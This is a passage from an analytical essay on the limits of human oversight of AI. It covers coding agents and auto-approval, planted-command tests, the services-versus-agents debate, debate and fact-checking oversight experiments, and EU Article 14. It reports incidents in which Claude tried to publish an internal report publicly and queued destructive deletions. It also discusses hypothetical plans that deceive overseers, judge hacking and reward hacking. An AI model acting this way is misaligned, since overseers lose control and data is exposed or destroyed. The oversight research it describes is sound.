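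Knowing about an issue may help people resist AI persuasion a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' research, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Officials also have colleagues who can challenge a recommendation, and they usually have to justify it in writing. But they may use the same adviser every day for years, and anyone who wanted to influence a government would put far more effort into one minister than into one voter. The doctors who followed planted errors after a 20-hour course show that professional training does not always prevent automation bias, but those errors were simply wrong answers, not attempts to persuade.

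Some defences may take little effort. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson about AI gave people some protection, a more encouraging result than the one for labels on sponsored books. It is unclear whether such a lesson would still work after people had relied on a useful adviser for months.

Governments could find out by adapting the book experiment to a staff exercise. The organisers would prepare five plans that independent experts consider equally good, choose one at random and instruct the AI adviser to favour it. If the adviser had no influence, officials would choose that plan about 20% of the time, so any excess would measure how far the adviser had steered them. Repeating the exercise with the officials' usual review procedures would show how much of that excess the procedures remove.

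## Coding agents: handing the combining of results to AI

Many programmers let AI systems edit files, run commands and decide what to do with the results, often while nobody is watching. An AI adviser to a minister, by contrast, can mislead, but its advice has no effect until the minister acts on it. Programmers have probably handed over more to AI than people in any other field, and the companies that sell these systems have measured a good deal of this handover.

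### From suggestions to unattended work

The first widely used AI coding tools suggested the next few lines of a program, and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. Chatbots could write longer pieces of code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff used early chatbots between 2023 and 2025 to produce short snippets, which they copied into a text editor. Programmers still did all the integration. They decided where each snippet belonged, ran the program, read any error messages and took them back to the chatbot.

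A coding agent carries out that whole cycle. If a user asks it to make a web page load faster, it searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests and uses any failures to choose its next change. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally requested approval for every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as a safe default, but says it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. If a task needs 100 commands, and each takes the user 24 seconds to notice and approve and then six seconds to run, the agent waits for the user for 40 of the task's 50 minutes. Without the requests, the task would take ten minutes, and the user could do something else in the meantime.

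Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on the main plans for individuals and teams would start without these approval requests. Instead, an automated check reviews the agent's actions, letting safe ones through and blocking risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. In October, Anthropic said it would make this the default in most of its Claude apps.

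Other companies have moved in the same direction. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that engineers now supervise autonomous digital teams. Some of the pressure comes from managers. Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in some groups by the end of 2025, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. These percentages don't show who decided what the code should do.

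### Approving without checking

Claude Code users approved 97% of the requests they saw. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because if 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of all commands. Similarly, a low rejection rate in target review may only mean that the target list is good. A better test is to plant dangerous requests and see whether users reject them.

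In a test that Anthropic paid for, a research vendor gave 1,053 professional testers a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

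| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the software's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught six, so these commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

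People also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Like the breast-screening readers, they were looking for something rare among many harmless cases.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts its users less. The testers also had little to lose from a deleted file, because they were not working on their own projects. Programmers probably pay more attention to work they care about, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the software.

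The company also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had chosen their own settings and the comparison excluded unflagged sessions.

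A better check may still not reduce the number of accidents, because an agent that never has to wait can run more commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and an agent runs 100 a day, a person who catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones lets one through about every 12 days, compared with about every 91 days for the automated check. If the unattended agent then runs eight times as many commands, it gets a dangerous one through about every 11 days, roughly as often as with the person checking.

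### Giving up the check a little at a time

Many users had stopped checking before Anthropic changed the default. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about commands. Almost half had written standing permissions, many of them broad enough to cover practically anything.

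These users could end up handing over integration just by getting tired of one kind of request, without ever deciding to. Years earlier, a reader of Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* had asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small addition seemed a good idea at the time. At the payroll company Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, constant requests were pushing engineers toward switching off approval entirely, so the company adopted the automated check instead.

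Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) In Drexler's terms, experienced users had moved from participation to monitoring.

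Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are watching actively. This is plausible, since users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. But users who don't approve actions in advance also have more mistakes left to catch, so their higher interruption rate doesn't show that monitoring catches as many mistakes as careful approval would.

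On Anthropic's public interface for developers, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing one line, but only 67% in the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

The agent itself provides some of the remaining oversight. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for asking was to offer a choice between approaches. A person is therefore still involved in some of the integration, but the AI now chooses which questions to ask them.

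### Checking the plan and the finished code

Approving individual commands was probably a poor use of human judgment. Users rejected 3% of requests to approve a command but 39% of the plans Claude Code submitted. Plans come up far less often than commands, and the user knows better than anyone what the program is for. People therefore seem to contribute more by guiding the work than by taking part in every step, as Drexler suggested. However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% does not show that people would recognise a dangerous plan.

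Some dangerous steps are not in the plan. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A person who had approved the original upload would not have known that publication was a possibility. In another incident, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The automated check stopped Claude in both incidents.

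People can also check the work at the end. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. At Nuro, a self-driving-car company, agents work on research problems overnight and have pull requests ready for review by morning. Customers on Anthropic's team and enterprise plans who adopted the automated check produced about 25% more pull requests.

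Reviewers then have more to read. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code, and includes a chart in which code output per person reaches eight times its earlier level. If each engineer on a team writes 500 lines a week and spends five hours reviewing a colleague's 500, each line gets 36 seconds of review. If everyone writes eight times as much and still has five hours for review, each line gets 4.5 seconds.

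How much this matters depends on how else the team can test the code. Google's agents are rewriting more than 800,000 lines at the core of its Fuchsia operating system in Rust, a programming language designed to avoid memory errors, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). At 36 seconds a line, one person would need 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to review it all. Google is putting the code through audits, simulated runs and review before using it.

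Translating code from one programming language to another is unusually easy to check, because engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. After agents partly rewrote a video decoder, for instance, engineers could see that it still produced identical video. A new feature has no old version to compare with, so the reviewer has to know what the code should do, which makes an eightfold increase in output much harder to review.

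### Why agents might beat tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects people to replace tools with agents, partly because humans are the slowest step. Gwern adds that removing them can make economic sense even if the AI is worse than the person in many respects, as long as it is much better in one that matters, such as cost. Users also tend to want a job done, such as being driven somewhere, rather than good advice on how to do it.

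Coding agents support this argument, although the gain so far is modest. The task with 100 commands went five times faster without approval requests, but Anthropic's customers who adopted the automated check produced only 25% more pull requests. They still had to decide what to build and review the agents' work, and some may already have been working without approval requests. They may also have been more productive to begin with.

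Gwern also argues that choosing actions makes a system better at thinking, because it can decide what to find out next. This would matter even if speed didn't. Suppose a program worked last month and fails today, and one of the 1,000 changes made since then caused the fault. A system that can choose each test after seeing the last result can start with the version halfway through and keep halving the range that could contain the fault, so it needs at most ten tests. A system that has to list all its tests in advance needs 999 to be certain of finding the fault.

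Statisticians get a similar benefit from checking a trial's results as they arrive, because they can often stop after a fraction of the cases that a fixed-size trial would need. Gwern finds the same benefit in neural networks that learn which parts of an input need the most computation, and in systems that choose which examples to learn from.

The essay also gives a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool on every task, and better wherever acting helps. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can decline to act and just report its answer. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. The proof does not rule out that agents are only as intelligent as tools.

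But the proof compares an agent with a tool working alone, whereas the proposal for narrow AI pairs the tool with a person. A programmer can run the ten tests, look at each result and choose the next version, but doing this for 10,000 tests would be impractical. Gwern's second argument therefore depends partly on the first, because people can supply the choices that make a tool more intelligent, but only at their own speed and where they choose well.

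Armstrong's post also raises the possibility that when someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, because the tool is an extremely useful resource that the person already controls. A critic in the discussion replied that a tool with a finite task and an instruction to stop would not do this. Another participant answered that the plan could still be bad even if the tool stopped after suggesting it. In programming, people have built agents without a tool suggesting it.

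### Strong services and weak ones

In 2019, Drexler answered such arguments by saying that a system of bounded services could do whatever a unified agent could, so there would be little reason to build the agent. Ngo replied that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make sure it is safe by itself, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

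Ngo illustrated the second difficulty with his own critique of Drexler. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he went. He could not see how to divide this work between one service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. Programming has the same problem, because separate services for writing, testing and documenting a program would each need information about the program's purpose and what the others had done.

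He also expected a division of labour that an AI learns in training to outcompete one that people can understand, because people are not clever enough to design the best one. And if many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to build one system that has them all.

Shah thought a service could have a broad understanding of the world and still do a bounded job. A translation system has to know something about almost every subject, but it only translates. This argument works well for translation but is less convincing for an overseer, the service that coordinates the others, which has to plan, assign work and follow complex projects over a long time. Ngo expected an overseer to be dangerous if it had goals, because it could use all the other services to pursue them. Shah agreed that services with long-term goals would be dangerous, but expected the overseer to consist of bounded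 services too.

Developers of coding agents have mostly accepted the first difficulty to avoid the second. They give the whole task to a powerful general model and restrict what it may do. The resulting systems are competitive, but their safety depends on the restrictions and on how the model behaves within them.

### A plan maker connected to a plan executor

People already disagreed in 2019 about whether this recreates the general agent that the proposal was meant to avoid. Wei Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that executes them and give both access to the internet.

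Shah first answered that both parts would be bounded. The plan maker might think for an hour and deliver a plan, and the executor would read it and carry out the next step. The combination would be generally intelligent, but he did not expect it to seek power or resist being switched off, which are dangerous subgoals because they help with almost any long-term goal.

Dai replied that a bounded service can still produce a dangerous plan. A request to cure cancer might yield a plan that causes human extinction, including steps to deceive anyone who might stop it. A person who read the plan could reject it. But someone who wanted an agent quickly would remove the part of the planner that made its plans suitable for people to read, and have it produce plans for the executor instead.

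Shah conceded that his first answer was wrong. The dangerous subgoals would be in the plan, one level above the services. He still thought this was easier to deal with, although he could not fully explain why. People can inspect a plan before it is carried out, and a separate model of what people approve of can check it. Nobody has trained the combined system toward a single long-term goal, so its goal depends on what the user requests. A unified agent might be too opaque to inspect, and might not let anyone change its goal. Shah granted that these differences did not clearly solve any major problem.

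Claude Code gives some support to both views. It produces plans that people read and often reject, and a separate check catches most of the dangerous commands, much as Shah proposed. Its tasks were also short. Anthropic found that in early 2026 the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and only one in 1,000 lasted longer than about 45 minutes. But users removed human checks that slowed them down, as Dai expected people in a hurry to do. And the attempt to publish a company report did not require any long-term goal, since Claude was trying to finish an upload.

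So connecting the parts brings back an agent, in that the system chooses and carries out its own steps. These agents are also becoming general. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of their actions on Anthropic's public interface, and the rest included customer service, sales and finance. They still differ from the agent that worried Dai in that people set a new goal for each task and the task ends. That protection weakens as people set broader goals and let the agents run for longer.

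### One general model in many roles

Drexler's report on narrow AI services proposed a collection of separate systems, each good at one thing. Today the same language model can translate a contract, answer a medical question and write a program. In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report in light of these models and acknowledged that they were unlike anything he had expected.

He nevertheless thought the services model fitted quite well. Developers adapt a general model to a particular role through further training and instructions, and he argued that its general ability makes this easier. He has a point, because a narrow AI service is defined by its bounded job and not by the system that does it.

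A narrow job gives less protection than a narrow system, though. AlphaFold can't run a company, because it can only predict protein structures. A general model that works as a translator has other abilities, and it is kept to translation mainly by its training, instructions and permissions. A user can change the instructions and permissions in seconds. An inspector who wanted to know whether a ministry was using narrow AI would therefore have to check repeatedly how the ministry had set it up.

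Drexler conceded part of this. He had argued that general agents would be more complex than services, but now thought language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened that argument. Depending on its instructions, a model could play an AI with modest, bounded goals or propose plans for conquering the world. He thought people would probably develop general agents, but still saw no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable or safer than a group of agents with focused tasks.

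Using one model in many roles also makes it harder to check one service with another. If the same model writes the code, reviews it and decides which commands are safe, it may make the same mistake in all three roles. Drexler recommends using systems with different abilities, knowledge and roles. Some would compete to propose solutions and others to find flaws in them. The critics would keep no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not learn to cooperate with the systems they criticise. A company that buys everything from one supplier would need to make an extra effort to arrange this.

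### How much of AI research people have handed over

Drexler thought AI research was the field where people could most easily supervise from outside without slowing the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. According to figures from the report given in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

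Such a large change in who writes the code may speed up research only a little if other work takes most of the time. Someone still has to choose the experiments, and they still take time to run. If writing code takes up 30% of a research project and becomes ten times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of about 1.4 times.

The 88% figure also doesn't show how much people contribute. An engineer who types two corrections would count as contributing, as would one who redesigns the whole change. Most changes evidently involve some human help, but people could be doing much of the thinking or very little of it.

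At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times it had contributed to the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release, but that he did not claim the process runs by itself. Google had released four of these models between 13 October and 18 November.

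The interview may not contradict the October report. A lab can release models more often without improving them faster, and AI can contribute a great deal to progress that would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu also has products to promote. The report is better evidence on whether research had sped up by autumn, but its finding could soon be out of date. Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep human oversight of the process.

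Models can do increasingly long tasks. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR put it at nearly five hours for the later model Claude Opus 4.5, according to Anthropic. If it doubled every four months, it would grow from five hours to 40, a full working week, in a year.

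When a model succeeds only half the time, somebody has to find out which results are wrong. Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. The health ministry's epidemic plan has no such answer, so the ministry could learn much less from a similar time horizon about whether it could leave the planning to an AI.

People may also be giving coding agents less freedom than the agents can handle, as Anthropic concluded in February. It compared its longest Claude Code turns, which lasted around 45 minutes, with METR's five-hour estimate. The two figures measure different things, because METR's is based on how long the work would take a person, and an agent may finish it much sooner. But the longest turns had lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' trust was growing as well as the models' ability.

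Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent is probably doing more of the integration well, but in programming it can run the code to check whether the parts fit together. Staff may also have learned to give clearer instructions.

Programmers first handed over the approval of commands, because people did it badly and waiting for them held up the work. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when a change affects important live systems. Choosing which results matter is riskier to hand over, because somebody will notice if a command deletes the wrong files, but a research team may never learn that its AI left out the most important finding.

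## Two ways to strengthen the human check: assisted fact-checking and the EU oversight duty

Programmers stopped approving commands partly because they were bad at it. Another response to a weak human check is to strengthen it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested ways for AI to help people catch another AI's mistakes, and the European Union has made effective human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems.

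### Checking facts with an AI's help

The DeepMind work is part of amplified oversight, the study of how AI can help people supervise AI systems, including ones that outperform them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave users and asked paid online workers whether each was accurate. The workers could search the web but had no particular skill in checking facts.

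An AI fact-checker did the same task. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence by the share of runs that gave that verdict.

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for a majority vote among them, so letting the workers overrule the AI everywhere would have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority vote. Jain and colleagues used the workers' verdict on these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the other 1,638. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 correct verdicts out of 1,918.

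Doctors using GPT-4 had to work out for themselves when to disagree with it. Jain and colleagues used the confidence score to decide this for the workers, who had to read only 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which probably overstates the gain slightly.

The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with the hard sentences. One group saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its verdict. When that hidden verdict was correct, these workers were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When it was wrong, they did about as well as workers without help. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided workers, even though the screen had warned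 them in several places that the AI could be misleading. Overall, the extra information did not significantly improve their accuracy.

In a larger experiment with the quotations, the majority vote was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, bringing accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because the researchers let earlier participants take part again. In a later round, individual workers without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped these practised workers significantly, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

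The human work was also slow. At about 15 ratings an hour and between five and six ratings per sentence, people would need roughly 100 hours to rate the 280 hard sentences. They got about 67 more of these right than the AI alone, so each extra correct answer took about an hour and a half. Checking all 1,918 sentences this way would take nearly seven times as long.

### Harder tasks

People can check many facts by looking them up. Jain has since led two follow-ups on a wider range of tasks, the second at the nonprofit Sampura Research.

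*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions that tested knowledge, reading of long documents and the ability to spot deception. Dividing the questions between people and AI by confidence produced 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI was also about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was little help in deciding which questions people should answer.

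Xu and colleagues also tried splitting difficult questions into parts and asking people to answer the parts where the AI was unsure. This helped with looking up facts and reading long documents, although the samples were small. It did not help at all with spotting deception. The researchers suspect that the AI split up the content of a conversation, so nobody was asked to judge whether a speaker was being deceptive. An integrator who receives separate reports from several narrow services could miss a problem in the same way.

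The second follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI models and plans that an AI agent might carry out. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the group's decision. Some groups saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short explanation. Others worked through parts of the task that Google's Gemini had laid out, often with Gemini's answers already filled in.

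The override formula from chess shows the effect of this help. The figures below are percentages of all the items, calculated from the results of Shi and colleagues, and may not add up because of rounding.

| Help for the group | AI alone | AI errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 65.3 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 62.5 |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 65.3 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 61.7 |
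| None, compared with Gemini | 63.4 | 13.2 | 14.2 | 62.5 |
| Parts laid out by Gemini | 63.4 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 64.5 |

With either kind of help, people changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but also corrected far fewer errors. Gemini's help raised the group's overall accuracy by two points, but the groups became worse at catching Gemini's mistakes, so overall accuracy alone was a misleading measure of oversight here. The groups also recognised fewer unsafe agent plans, 84.9% instead of 89.7%.

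Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the help caused the changes. The helping models also could not search the web, but the versions answering alone could on two of the datasets, so some of the suggestions were probably worse than the answers those versions gave.

The results also give a good reason to keep people involved. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided group would have been right 78% of the time, almost 13 percentage points more often than Sonnet alone. On items set aside for testing, pairing people with either AI offered more room for improvement than pairing the two AIs, because people's errors overlapped less with an AI's. But it was hard to identify the items on which to trust people. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings. Even when they picked the best rule for each after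 seeing the results, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources.

People in these experiments could still do much of the work themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. On their own, people were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After questioning a language model, they were right 71% of the time, but the model alone would have scored 75%.

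Each person had one question on which the model's own first answer was wrong. In 72 of these 192 cases, the person still reached the right answer. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the person got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. People therefore caught about a fifth of the model's errors by questioning it, even in subjects they did not know, but they also rejected enough of its correct answers to outweigh this benefit.

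### Two AIs arguing before a judge

A person who cannot find the flaw in an answer may recognise it when someone points it out. AI critics and debate are both based on this idea. Critics look for faults in another AI's work, while in debate two AIs defend opposite answers and a person or weaker AI judges them. CriticGPT, a critic from OpenAI, was better at finding errors than individual people were, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

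Debate has had some success correcting people's mistaken beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged the groups so that about half started with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

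The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Having someone argue the other side therefore seems to have protected people from a misleading adviser. But the judges were still not reliable, since a coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

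Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not help. This suggests a ministry should record its officials' separate judgments before they meet. Shi and colleagues likewise recommend testing whether people do better if they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI produced mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while that of the small model Gemma fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when they had to agree on an answer. A weak AI that developers trust is therefore not necessarily a good substitute for a person.

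Debate can partly make up for a judge's limitations, at least in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment that weakened an AI judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. This judge became more reliable when a critic replied to an AI's answer, and more reliable still when that AI could respond. A judge of normal strength gained nothing from the extra response. But the weakened judge with a critic was still much less reliable than the normal judge with one.

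None of these experiments shows that people can supervise an AI whose work is far beyond them. The researchers needed to know the right answers in order to score the judges. Nobody would have an answer key for a plan to contain a new epidemic or stop a rival's dangerous AI.

### The helper as a channel of influence

An AI that helps people check another AI also selects what they see. Hiding its verdict, as Jain and colleagues did, removes the most obvious pressure to agree with it. But the AI still selected the quotations, and an accurate quotation can mislead if the next paragraph of the source contradicts it. In the persuasion experiments, the number of factual claims an AI made predicted much of its influence, so showing people only evidence could be an effective way to steer them.

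The fact-checker in the DeepMind study made ordinary mistakes but had no incentive to deceive, and the debaters in Carro and colleagues' study had not learned to persuade their particular judges. If developers rewarded a helper whenever a person accepted its conclusion, it could learn which quotations people find convincing. Carro and colleagues call this danger "judge hacking", in which an AI learns to exploit a judge's biases. They cite research in which training by debate improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit an AI judge.

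Debate offers some protection because the second AI can supply whatever the first has left out. This works only if the second AI can identify the omission and has an incentive to report it, so the services Shah suggested for pointing out people's blind spots would have to differ from the AI they check. The ministry would also need to let its staff search for evidence themselves, as the fact-checkers could, and give them time to do so.

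### What Article 14 requires

Jain and colleagues argue that meeting a duty in European law requires getting people and AI to perform better together. The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Under the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the organisation that will use it.

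The provider must also enable the people in charge of oversight to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of their possible automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

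The organisation using the system, known in the law as the deployer, has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A company that gives the job to an employee who is not allowed to reject the AI's recommendation would break this rule.

The law requires providers to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness does not reliably prevent it. The fact-checkers still showed the bias after warnings, as did the doctors after training.

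A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the rule does not stop both people from relying on the same evidence, such as one blurred photograph, and then the second check adds little, as with the reviewers at Minab.

EU or national lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule if they consider the rule disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

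Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | New systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | New high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |
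| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers further copies of the same model, so a company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers without complying with Article 14, as long as it did not significantly change the design.

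The July changes also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A separate rule still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

### Whether the duty protects people or the system

Ben Green objected to duties of this kind before the EU adopted its Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight that such policies expect of them. He concluded that the policies also do harm, because they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the algorithm's seller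 can blame that official.

Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Supporters of a legal duty can reply that it makes particular organisations responsible and gives them a reason to design better systems. Without Article 14, a provider could sell a system that nobody can interrupt and leave the customer to deal with the consequences. The DeepMind experiments suggest that design matters, since the same AI helped or misled people depending on what it displayed. A provider that had to show effective oversight would have a reason to run such experiments before selling its product.

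How far this answers Green's objection depends on what regulators accept as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a screen has an override button and that staff have attended a course. If regulators accepted that, Green's objection would still apply almost in full, because neither fact shows that staff can tell when to press the button.

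An experiment would be much more informative, provided that it measured more than overall accuracy. The groups that Gemini helped became more accurate overall while catching fewer of its errors. A regulator would need to plant known errors and count how many the overseers stopped, as Utah could do with its acne prescriptions. It would also need to count the correct results they rejected. If people made the results worse, the provider should have to change the design or stop presenting human oversight as a safeguard.

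This would bring Article 14 close to Green's own proposal, except that he also wants the public to decide whether an agency should use the system. Even excellent oversight of an algorithm that ranks welfare claimants would not settle whether the government should rank them.

### American rules on lethal force

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Like Article 14, the Pentagon's policy on human judgment is partly a rule about design, because systems must let commanders and operators exercise that judgment. The policy does not require a person to approve every attack.

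The bills in Congress that would require a person to authorise lethal force are clearer and easier to enforce than the Pentagon's wording. They would prohibit a weapon that selects and attacks people without anyone's approval, but people had approved the strike on the school in Minab.

A stronger bill could borrow from the European rules and require two people to confirm a target separately, using at least one source outside the original database. It could also give each person the authority and time to refuse. Congress would have to allow exceptions for defence against incoming missiles, where waiting for two people to confirm could be fatal.

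### Which complaints the remedies answer

Dividing work by confidence addresses slowness more than the other three complaints about human integrators, because people review only the cases where the AI's confidence is low. It saves less time if the AI is often confident and wrong, since someone then has to look for errors among the cases the AI decided alone. Article 14 does not speed people up, but the deployer's duty to provide support could protect them from impossible workloads if regulators interpret it to include enough time for each decision.

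Both remedies are mainly meant to improve people's judgment. Showing people evidence without a verdict has worked where they could assess it, and debate has helped some people correct false beliefs. The law could require organisations to test such methods, but it cannot supply one for tasks on which none has worked.

Neither remedy gives much protection against an AI adviser that tries to manipulate the person checking it. Article 14 covers automation bias, which is a different problem from manipulation. Another part of the AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but an overseer would still have to recognise the manipulation. Debate is the more promising defence, if the opposing AI is independent and is rewarded for exposing what the first one hides.

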